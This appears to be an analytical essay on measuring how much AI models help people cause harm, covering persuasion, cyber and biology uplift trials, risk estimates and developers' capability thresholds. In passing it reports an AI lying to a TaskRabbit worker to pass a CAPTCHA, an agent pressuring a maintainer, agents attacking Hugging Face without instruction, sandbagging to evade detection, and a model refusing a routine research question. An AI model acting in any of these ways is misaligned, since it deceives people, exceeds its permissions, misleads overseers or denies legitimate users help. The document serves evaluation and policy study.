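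Both comparisons are between a model and a skilled person, so they don't measure how much a persuader gains by using the model. An organisation that already employs good canvassers would gain less than an unskilled person who can't afford to hire any. Either could gain more from holding more conversations than from being more persuasive in each one. Suppose a canvasser raises £60 a day from 30 conversations, or £2 per conversation. A model that raised £6 in each of 3,000 conversations would raise £18,000, which is 300 times as much. Only a factor of three comes from being more persuasive. The remaining factor of 100 depends on finding 3,000 people willing to talk to the model, which may be the harder part outside a study.

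Trust makes a target easier to cheat, whereas it makes a malicious novice less dangerous when the model's advice is bad. Making models more accurate doesn't protect the target, because a persuader can mislead people with carefully chosen facts.

Some operations involve a human target as well as a user. Anthropic describes a China-based operator who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to plan a covert attempt to recruit people in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived, but declined several of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation. The operator could have hired an interpreter or used translation software instead, so the uplift is what Claude added beyond those options. It could be considerable, since an interpreter might refuse or reveal the plan, and clumsy translations would make people suspicious. The harm depends more on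 whether anyone in Syria agreed to anything, which can't be judged from the fluency of the messages.

Cheaper tests replace the human target with another model. In 2024, Wan and colleagues had several models try to deceive simulated victims in 250 test conversations each. Human graders scored a small sample on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.9 and Llama 3 405B an average of 2.6. An AI grader's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.89).

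That agreement shows that the AI grader could stand in for the human ones, but the simulated victims may still behave differently from real ones, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. This possibility deserves attention because simulated patients in the trial of medical advice failed to predict how real people would use a chatbot. The test also compared models only with each other, so it doesn't estimate how much any of them would add to what a human fraudster can already do.

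### Models that get people to act for them

A model with a task of its own can also persuade people to do what it cannot. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 needed a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an AI agent that pressured one of the people who maintain a shared program.

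An ordinary uplift trial can't measure how well a model persuades strangers to help it, because the trial's volunteers decide what to ask the model. Researchers would have to give the model a task and count how often strangers agreed to help. Strangers who knew about the test in advance would be on their guard, and testing people without their knowledge would need a strong ethical justification.

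## What happens as the model needs less from the person

Models now need people's help with far fewer tasks than GPT-4 did in 2023, although progress has been much faster in computing than in biology. Uplift evaluations assume that the model can't cause the harm by itself. That assumption is easier to check as a matter of degree, by asking how much a person still has to supply.

### Counting the help in bits

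Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in 2024. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues tested early Gemini models on tasks an AI system might need to do to spread and sustain itself, such as installing software on a new server. A model that fails such a task scores zero whether it nearly finished or never got started, so the researchers also estimated how many bits of expert help the model would need to finish.

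A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely. Suppose the model is about to take a wrong step. The expert has it produce eight options, one of which is right, and picks that one. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of options left, so three answers are enough to single out one in eight, and the expert has supplied 3 bits. In general, picking one of N options supplies

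log₂ N bits

and the bits for each step add up to a total for the task.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has 20 steps and the model gets 15 of them right by itself. At four of the others, the expert picks one of eight options, which takes 3 bits each time. At the hardest step, the expert needs 64 options to find a good one, and picking it takes 6 bits. The expert therefore supplies 4 × 3 + 6 = 18 bits in total.

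The total also gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of finishing alone. If one option in eight is right at a step, an unaided model has a 1 in 8 chance of choosing it, so a model that is b bits short has about a 2⁻ᵇ chance of completing the task. That is 1 in 262,144 for a model that is 18 bits short, and 1 in 16 for a later model that is only 4 bits short. Counting completed tasks could easily miss this very large improvement, because the older model would almost certainly fail all of ten unaided attempts, and the newer one would still have slightly more than a 50% chance of failing them all.

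The measure doesn't account for who can give the help. Picking the right one of eight options counts as 3 bits, even though an expert may see the answer at once and a novice may have no idea. The measure also can't count physical labor, money or access to a building.

Later proposals record people's involvement more directly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests first running an agent on a task without a user, then adding a user who logs each kind of help. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems that do chemistry by dividing the number of points where a person must intervene by the number of consequential decisions. A system that makes 40 such decisions and must stop for a person at four of them scores 0.1.

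That ratio describes how a laboratory runs its system, but it is a poor guide to misuse. Designers can make an agent more or less autonomous without changing its abilities, and someone who wants the harmful result could remove all four stops. To assess misuse, researchers need to count only the help that the task would fail without.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The person's share of the work has shrunk most clearly in cyber attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on it, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine milestones, so researchers can track the progress of models that don't finish.

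No model had completed all 32 steps of the task before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the three complete runs, its average falls to about 18, only slightly above that of Opus 4.6. This suggests that most attempts succeeded or failed at a few hard steps in the middle.

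AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. The rise could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability isn't limited to one model or one test.

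By the conversion used above, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is about 1.7 bits short, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is about 0.7 bits short. An attacker may not need an expert to supply even those bits, because the attacker can tell fairly easily whether an attack has worked and can run the model again if it hasn't. At 30 per cent per attempt, three independent attempts would give a 66 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97 per cent.

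People still supplied the instruction to attack, the computing power and the first foothold in the network. Getting that foothold normally takes some skill, but criminals already sell such access to each other. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and can't say how it would do against well-defended ones. Repeated attempts would also be riskier on a real network, where a failed attack may alert the owner.

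Developers can restrict who gives such instructions to their best models, but similar abilities soon appear in models that anyone can download. AISI found that one downloadable model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

In July 2026, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, according to a METR investigation covered in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

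### What biology still needs from people

Agents now do very well on the computer work in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models and a group of qualified biologists three tasks that combined biology with programming: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, programming a laboratory robot to join such pieces, and solving a sensitive design problem with no published method. The paper reports that every model beat the median biologist on every task. The best models had perfect scores on the first two tasks, while the biologists averaged 33 and 20 per cent.

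This comparison probably exaggerates the models' lead in biology. Some of the biologists' mistakes were programming errors, they had at most five hours for each task, and only 9 to 13 of them attempted each one. Three models refused every version of the sensitive problem, so the claim that all the models beat the biologists can't be checked for that task. Still, many of the Active Site volunteers went wrong when choosing pieces of DNA, and a user who could hand a similar choice to a recent agent might avoid that mistake.

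Liu and colleagues then tested the robot programming in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographed the robot, explained where each liquid was, ran the model's programs and passed back any error messages. The assistant supplied hardly any scientific judgement, and all three experiments joined the DNA correctly. It was an easy case, however, because the kit came with suitable materials and instructions, and the model only had to handle the joining step.

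*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a longer project that connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control remotely through software. The model designed experiments to find a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks carried out the experiments, and the results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next round. After six rounds in six months, the protein cost 40 per cent less to make than with the best published method. During the experiments, people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies.

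People also did a good deal between rounds. GPT-5 detected that repeated measurements disagreed, but Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and the team changed some of them. The team also bought ingredients the model had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. After the third round, it gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, and it isn't possible to tell how much of that was due to the model.

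OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed people to improve protocols and handle materials, and that it covered only one protein. The paper gives a fairly good picture of what people still had to do, but the project doesn't measure uplift because it had no control group of scientists using the same robots without GPT-5.

The table shows who supplied what in these tests.

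| | Simulated network attack | Joining DNA with a robot | Cheaper protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People |
| Plan | Model | Kit instructions, which the model turned into a program | Model, within limits set by people |
| Physical work | None | Robot, with an assistant | Robots, with staff to handle supplies |
| Fixing problems | Model | Model, once the assistant passed on the errors | Model and staff |
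| Access | Testers gave the model a foothold | Researchers had the robot and kit | Ginkgo was a partner |

Outside such partnerships, a customer has to get a laboratory to accept the work. In March 2026, Ginkgo launched a service that lets scientists submit a protocol in plain language and get an immediate price, R&D World reports. The customer may no longer need to know how to program a robot, but the laboratory's staff still handle the supplies and might notice a suspicious order. A malicious customer would not have to do the lab work themselves, but would depend on strangers who could refuse or call the police.

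Such laboratories also remain uncommon. The forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that far fewer exist than some people claim. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, also reported by R&D World, only 1 per cent saw AI delivering value in the wet lab, while 54 per cent saw it doing so in regulatory submissions and reporting.

Some specialists expect biology to follow computing soon. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that his organisation anticipates a "Mythos moment" for AI and biology. He may be right about the computer work, where a better model can be enough. Physical work also depends on equipment, supplies and staff, which don't improve with each new model. Homeland Security Newswire found no public evidence that an AI agent has even obtained biological materials on its own for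 a weapons project.

### When the user's skill stops mattering

A trial of novices becomes less informative as the model does more of the work. Suppose 5 per cent of novices and 50 per cent of experts complete a task with advice from a chatbot. Researchers need volunteers to measure these rates, because the result depends so much on the user. Now suppose an agent completes the task 60 per cent of the time after anyone types a one-sentence request. Novices and experts would succeed equally often, and researchers could get the same figure by running the agent repeatedly without volunteers.

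In RAND's cyber research, agents solved challenges that almost no volunteers could finish, even with a chatbot, which shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results. There is a similar gap on written biology questions. The latest models alone score between 55 and 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about twice the score of the novices who used models in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Those novices had older models, so part of the gap is due to progress since then.

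When the user's skill is no longer the limit, evaluators need to find out how far an agent gets with a bare instruction. They could start with a request a novice might write. If the agent fails, they could add help in small steps, first asking it to keep going, then giving a general hint, then having an expert choose among several options. The least help that works would indicate who could use the agent to cause harm. Almost anyone could if asking it to keep going is enough, but if it needs an expert's choice at one hard step, the danger is mostly limited to people who know enough to make that choice.

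When a model needs only bare instructions, one person can also make more attempts. Someone who has to spend weeks working through a project with a chatbot can manage one or two at a time, while someone who only types the goal can start a hundred if they can pay for the computing. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign had already moved partway toward this by leaving most of the work to the model.

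Monitoring or evaluating an agent one answer at a time can also miss the danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* points out that an agent might find a paper, write a script and suggest an experiment, where each step looks harmless but the sequence leads to something unsafe. It recommends monitoring the agent's plan as it develops.

### Why evaluators need both kinds of test

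Autonomy tests alone would miss much of the danger in biology, where a model can greatly help a person even if it cannot finish a project on its own.

People can also make an important difference in cyberattacks. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of two hard steps in an attack and always completes the rest. It would succeed 25 per cent of the time alone, and 50 per cent of the time with an expert who could reliably do one of the hard steps. Finding such gains requires an uplift trial in which skilled users work with agents.

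Uplift trials can't detect harm that an agent causes without a user. A trial that tests a model as a chatbot may also find little benefit, even if the model could do the whole job as an agent.

Running both tests also helps evaluators interpret a low score from volunteers. That score shouldn't reassure anyone if the same agent can finish the task alone. A poor result in either test could still be due to sandbagging.

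Several warning signs would show that the weak-model assumption is failing in a particular field:

- The model completes the whole harmful task from a bare instruction, even if only occasionally.
- People using the model do no better than the model alone, and experts using it do no better than novices.
- The remaining human steps take no special skill, or anyone can pay a company to do them without having to explain the purpose.
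- A system causes serious harm that nobody asked for.

In computing, the first sign has appeared only in simulations of weakly defended networks, and the Hugging Face attack is at least a mild case of the last sign. In biology, part of the second sign has appeared, but only for written protocols. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview working alone did at least as well as the typical biologist who used it. Cloud laboratories provide part of the third sign for routine, harmless work, although their staff can still refuse a customer. There is no public evidence of the first sign for a complete biological attack, so for now the main question in biology is still what a model adds to a person's abilities.

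## From a trial result to a risk estimate and a decision

A trial shows how much a model changes people's chance of success at a task. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs some idea of how much harm that change could cause. The formula Murray and colleagues applied to cyber attacks also works for other harms. It multiplies the number of people who try by the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. The harm a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it. Uplift trials measure only the chance of success, so estimates of the other factors have to come from history, intelligence work or judgement.

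### Why the number of attackers can matter more than the uplift

Suppose an excellent trial finds that a model raises the chance that some serious attack succeeds by 2 percentage points, from 1 to 3 per cent, and that the true gain is almost certainly between 1 and 3 points. One success would kill 100,000 people, and each attacker tries once. Nobody knows how many people try. It could be one every 20 years (0.05 a year) or five every year. The table gives the expected extra deaths per year.

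| People who try each year | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The risk estimate varies by a factor of three because of uncertainty about uplift, and by a factor of 100 because of uncertainty about attackers. Even if a trial showed that the gain was exactly 2 points, the estimate would still range from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year.

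Some decisions don't depend on the number of attackers. If the model has no effect on who tries, a gain of 2 points does twice as much harm as a gain of 1 point in every row of the table. A developer comparing two versions of a model can therefore learn a lot from a trial, but not whether either is safe enough to release.

The comparison is harder if the model also attracts new attackers. In the middle row, a model that doubled the number of attackers from 0.5 to 1 a year would add 2,500 deaths instead of 1,000.

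Safeguards reduce the added harm by stopping some attackers from getting help. If they stop 90 per cent of attackers, the 1,000 extra deaths in the middle of the table fall to 100. If they stop 99 per cent, the deaths fall to 10, a tenth as many.

### Estimates of the risk of an epidemic

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) contains the most explicit published calculation of this kind. It covers the case of an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make the virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

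He then supposes that future AI systems let an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a complex virus, and also help them plan an attack. Without further protections, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to make the virus grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because he assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

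His 90 per cent range for the deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000 deaths, with an equally wide range. These estimates are too uncertain to settle a close decision, and are mainly useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

In the Active Site trial, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of mid-2025 models on the three core tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, below the 10 in Righetti's laboratory condition. Those models therefore probably did not meet that condition, at least for undergraduates with eight weeks to work.

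The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to estimate the overall risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how various AI abilities would change that. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

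Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was five times their baseline.

There are reasons not to take the experts' answers so literally. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, but at 1.5 per cent for a good score on a written test, although the practical ability seems far more dangerous. People find it hard to compare small probabilities across imagined scenarios, so the gap probably means nothing.

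A later panel gives another reason for doubt. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after the o3 result was public, and their median forecast was again 0.3 per cent before they learned the outcome of the Active Site trial. Although the two panels had different members and slightly different questions, a benchmark result that should have multiplied the risk by five had no visible effect on the later forecast.

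The later panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The panel's answers moved closer together after members saw the trial result and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people also tend to move towards a group's view when they see it.

Righetti's estimates and the forecasts agree fairly well, with a baseline of a few tenths of a per cent and an increase to roughly 1 per cent or a little more. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he co-wrote the 2025 survey, used forecasting data in his own estimates and had the institute's help in finding reviewers.

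The experts expected the risk to fall from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent if frontier models stayed proprietary with strong safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Based on those median forecasts, the two measures together would remove almost 90 per cent of the added risk, but AI companies control only the first. The forecast also depends on the best models not being available for download, and downloadable models now score higher than virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

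### Putting safeguards into the estimate

Safeguards rarely stop everyone permanently, so their value depends largely on how much they slow people down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay to estimate risk. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit Redwood Research and other groups. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

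The developer first pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, and how long attackers would persist. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how many people would spend that long. The integral is an average of the chance of success over all attackers, from the least to the most persistent.

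In a hypothetical case, half the attackers give up after three months and the other half after six. Getting past the safeguards doubles the time every task takes, so an attacker gets as far in six months with the protected model as in three with the unprotected one.

| | Chance after 3 months | Chance after 6 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Unprotected model | 4% | 8% | 6% |
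| Protected model | 2% | 4% | 3% |

The model adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk without safeguards and 1.5 points with them. The safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk, even though every attacker can eventually get past them. A report that testers "broke" a model's safeguards is hard to interpret unless it includes how long they took.

Clymer and colleagues want red teams to keep testing after release, and the developer to correct any problem within a month. When they simulated a complete failure of the safeguards, using example settings, the risk took about three months to pass the acceptable limit. A month's delay would be safe in that case because attackers need time to finish a project. The researchers acknowledge that their method would not work for harms that someone could cause within days, which probably include many cyber attacks.

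AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as one path among several. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The calculation holds the number of attempts fixed and assumes AI affects risk only by saving time, so it leaves out any new attackers the AI attracts. They recommend choosing inputs that overstate the risk, but warn that overdoing this produces false alarms.

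One of their supporting arguments has weakened since 2025. They assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That inability is harder to assume for GPT-6 Astra, which can underperform when told to while mostly avoiding detection.

### How the thresholds are worded

Companies mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds, not on calculations of expected deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar pair, which match the levels OpenAI calls High and Critical elsewhere.

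| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | "A well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and using a novel weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
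| OpenAI High | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model does all the technical work on a regulated or novel biological threat | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's equivalent, which it calls a critical capability level, also concerns help to attackers with limited resources.

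The choice of actor determines whom to recruit for a trial. An undergraduate biologist could represent the person in CB-1 or High, but a trial for CB-2 would need a funded team of recent PhDs, and the benchmark would be a world-leading specialist's result. No published trial seems to have come close to that design.

A model doesn't clearly meet either of OpenAI's definitions if it greatly helps trained biologists with known weapons but is of little use to beginners. OpenAI's lowest tier even includes models that lower barriers for experts. This gap between the definitions matters if, as some critics argue, experts benefit from better models before beginners do.

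Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 stops it from rising with each release. But volunteers who use today's internet have newer material than the baseline includes, so a trial may find less uplift than there is under OpenAI's definition.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, such as filters and access controls. For CB-2, it would apply protections at least that strong to more kinds of request and share advice on the most worrying threats with policymakers. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, but does not promise to meet that standard by itself.

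Anthropic's stated reason is that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but a threshold protects the public less if the company that crosses it can fall short of its own recommendation. Anthropic does require approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, for any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

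### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its policy on if-then commitments, under which it would add stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. In practice, companies have added the safeguards before they had proof that a model had reached that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In July, OpenAI gave the same reason for protecting ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI now describes this as a general practice that it may follow even without direct evidence that a model has reached the new level.

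Both decisions came before the Active Site results, which showed no significant benefit to novices from models of that period. The results do not make the caution a mistake. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cost 20 times as much as needlessly protecting a harmless one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, protection is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is more than 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The trial could not exclude a gain of five percentage points on its core tasks, so it would hardly have justified removing the safeguards.

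By 2026 Anthropic had largely settled whether its models have CB-1 abilities. It treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as having them, and concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. This helps explain why it no longer runs an uplift trial for every model. Once the CB-1 protections are in place, another trial with novices can't trigger them again, though it could still show how much harm would follow if the protections failed.

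The verdict on Mythos 5.1 is not directly comparable with earlier ones because Anthropic has changed the higher threshold. In 2025 the threshold concerned a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026, between its assessments of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, to match the threat more closely. The current definition is clearer about who the actor is and what the actor lacks, but each revision makes it harder to tell whether models are getting closer to a fixed threshold.

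OpenAI repeated its 2025 approach in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, and had paused the parts of its work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of the company's models to do so. In biology, OpenAI still places Astra at High.

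The suspicion behind the cyber decision became a firm finding in less than a month. Biology has no way to confirm a suspicion that quickly, because a laboratory trial takes far longer than a company usually has before a release. A precautionary decision about biology may stand for years without anyone learning whether it was necessary.

These definitions may soon change again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the thresholds.

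### Objections to the decisions

Several of these judgements rest on fewer than ten experts, and the one on Mythos 5.1 had only three for chemistry. Outside reviewers objected to this. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times its resources.

A small panel can easily miss a view that a minority of specialists hold. If one specialist in five would consider a model a real substitute for rare expertise, a panel of three would have a 51 per cent chance of including nobody with that view. The chance is 11 per cent for a panel of ten and about 0.1 per cent for a panel of 30.

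Anthropic's own definition puts the number of leading specialists in the hundreds, and many of them would be unable or unwilling to take part. Experts can also give reasons that other people can check, so one expert's opinion is worth more than a single vote. These are fair reasons for consulting only a few of the very top specialists, but they don't explain why Anthropic could not find more than three chemists to judge how useful the model was.

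A trial result near a threshold can leave doubt about whether the model is below it. Claude Opus 4.5 came very close to Anthropic's limit in a written uplift trial. One critic accepted the company's conclusion that the model was below the threshold, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its similarity to earlier models. He would have been much less sure from the published trial alone.

Suppose a trial puts a model at 4.0, with a standard error of 0.8, on a scale where the threshold is 5.0. If nothing else is known about the model, there is about an 11 per cent chance that its true level is above the threshold. A company that goes by the most likely answer would declare the model safe, while one that applies the 5 per cent rule would protect it.

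Treating an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold solves much of this problem for CB-1 and High, where the protections already exist and cost the company relatively little. This is harder at the higher levels, because a company that could never quite rule out CB-2 would have to apply the stricter measures to every new model. It therefore has a strong incentive to decide that the evidence is good enough to rule CB-2 out. Companies could reduce the influence of this incentive by publishing in advance how sure they need to be before ruling out a level.

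Developers also assess their own models. At Anthropic, company specialists draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore reach CB-2 without a required outside review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. A yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

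Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outside groups a near-final version to test for some other risks, such as autonomy. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in August and divided responsibility for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other units. That team had run OpenAI's assessments of chemical and biological risks. The change could bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave nobody with the standing to object to a release.

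Developers have a practical reason to do the first assessment themselves, since they have the unprotected model and can't publish the most hazardous results. Outsiders can still check the assessment confidentially. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and allows the others to publish their criticisms. Those are good conditions, and there seems to be no strong reason to require review only for models that can automate AI research.

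Caution also hinders legitimate biology. Bede (2026) reports in *Asking open models about molecular biology* that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September with stronger safeguards, refused a routine research question about preparing clinical samples. The older Opus 5 and four leading downloadable models answered it. A molecular biologist graded the answers, and two of the downloadable models, at their highest settings, scored 85 per cent, compared with 75 for Opus 5.

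The same biologist wrote this single question and graded the answers, so the scores are weak evidence of the models' general quality. The refusal is more informative. Blocking a harmless question protects nobody if a freely available model answers it for a few pence, and it may send researchers to models whose safeguards are also weaker on dangerous questions.

Wrongful refusals are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose one biology user in a million intends harm, and a filter stops all of them but also blocks 1 per cent of everyone else. It blocks about 10,000 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. That may still be justified if an attack could kill millions, but the legitimate users it blocks might otherwise be developing vaccines or diagnostic tests.

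Anthropic exempts trusted users from some filters. This could remove much of the burden that filters place on established laboratories, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are. It also makes screening users more important, since some past attackers would have passed as legitimate scientists.

### What the law asks for

Companies designed most of this system themselves, but legal duties now cover part of it. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Under the Californian law, the document serves as the company's account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Under the European code, it is the public summary of a safety and security framework. That framework has to cover how the company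 assesses and reduces serious risks and protects its models from theft. The Californian law also defines critical safety incidents that developers may have to report.

These duties seem to let developers largely choose their own tests. Anthropic reported no trial with a control group for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's framework refers to evaluations, expert red teams and outside testing but doesn't commit the company to uplift trials. The law may therefore do more to make companies explain their conclusions than to improve the evidence behind them.

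The legal definitions cover much smaller harms than the companies' thresholds. OpenAI's framework for complying with the law covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and the company addresses the lower legal thresholds in separate documents.
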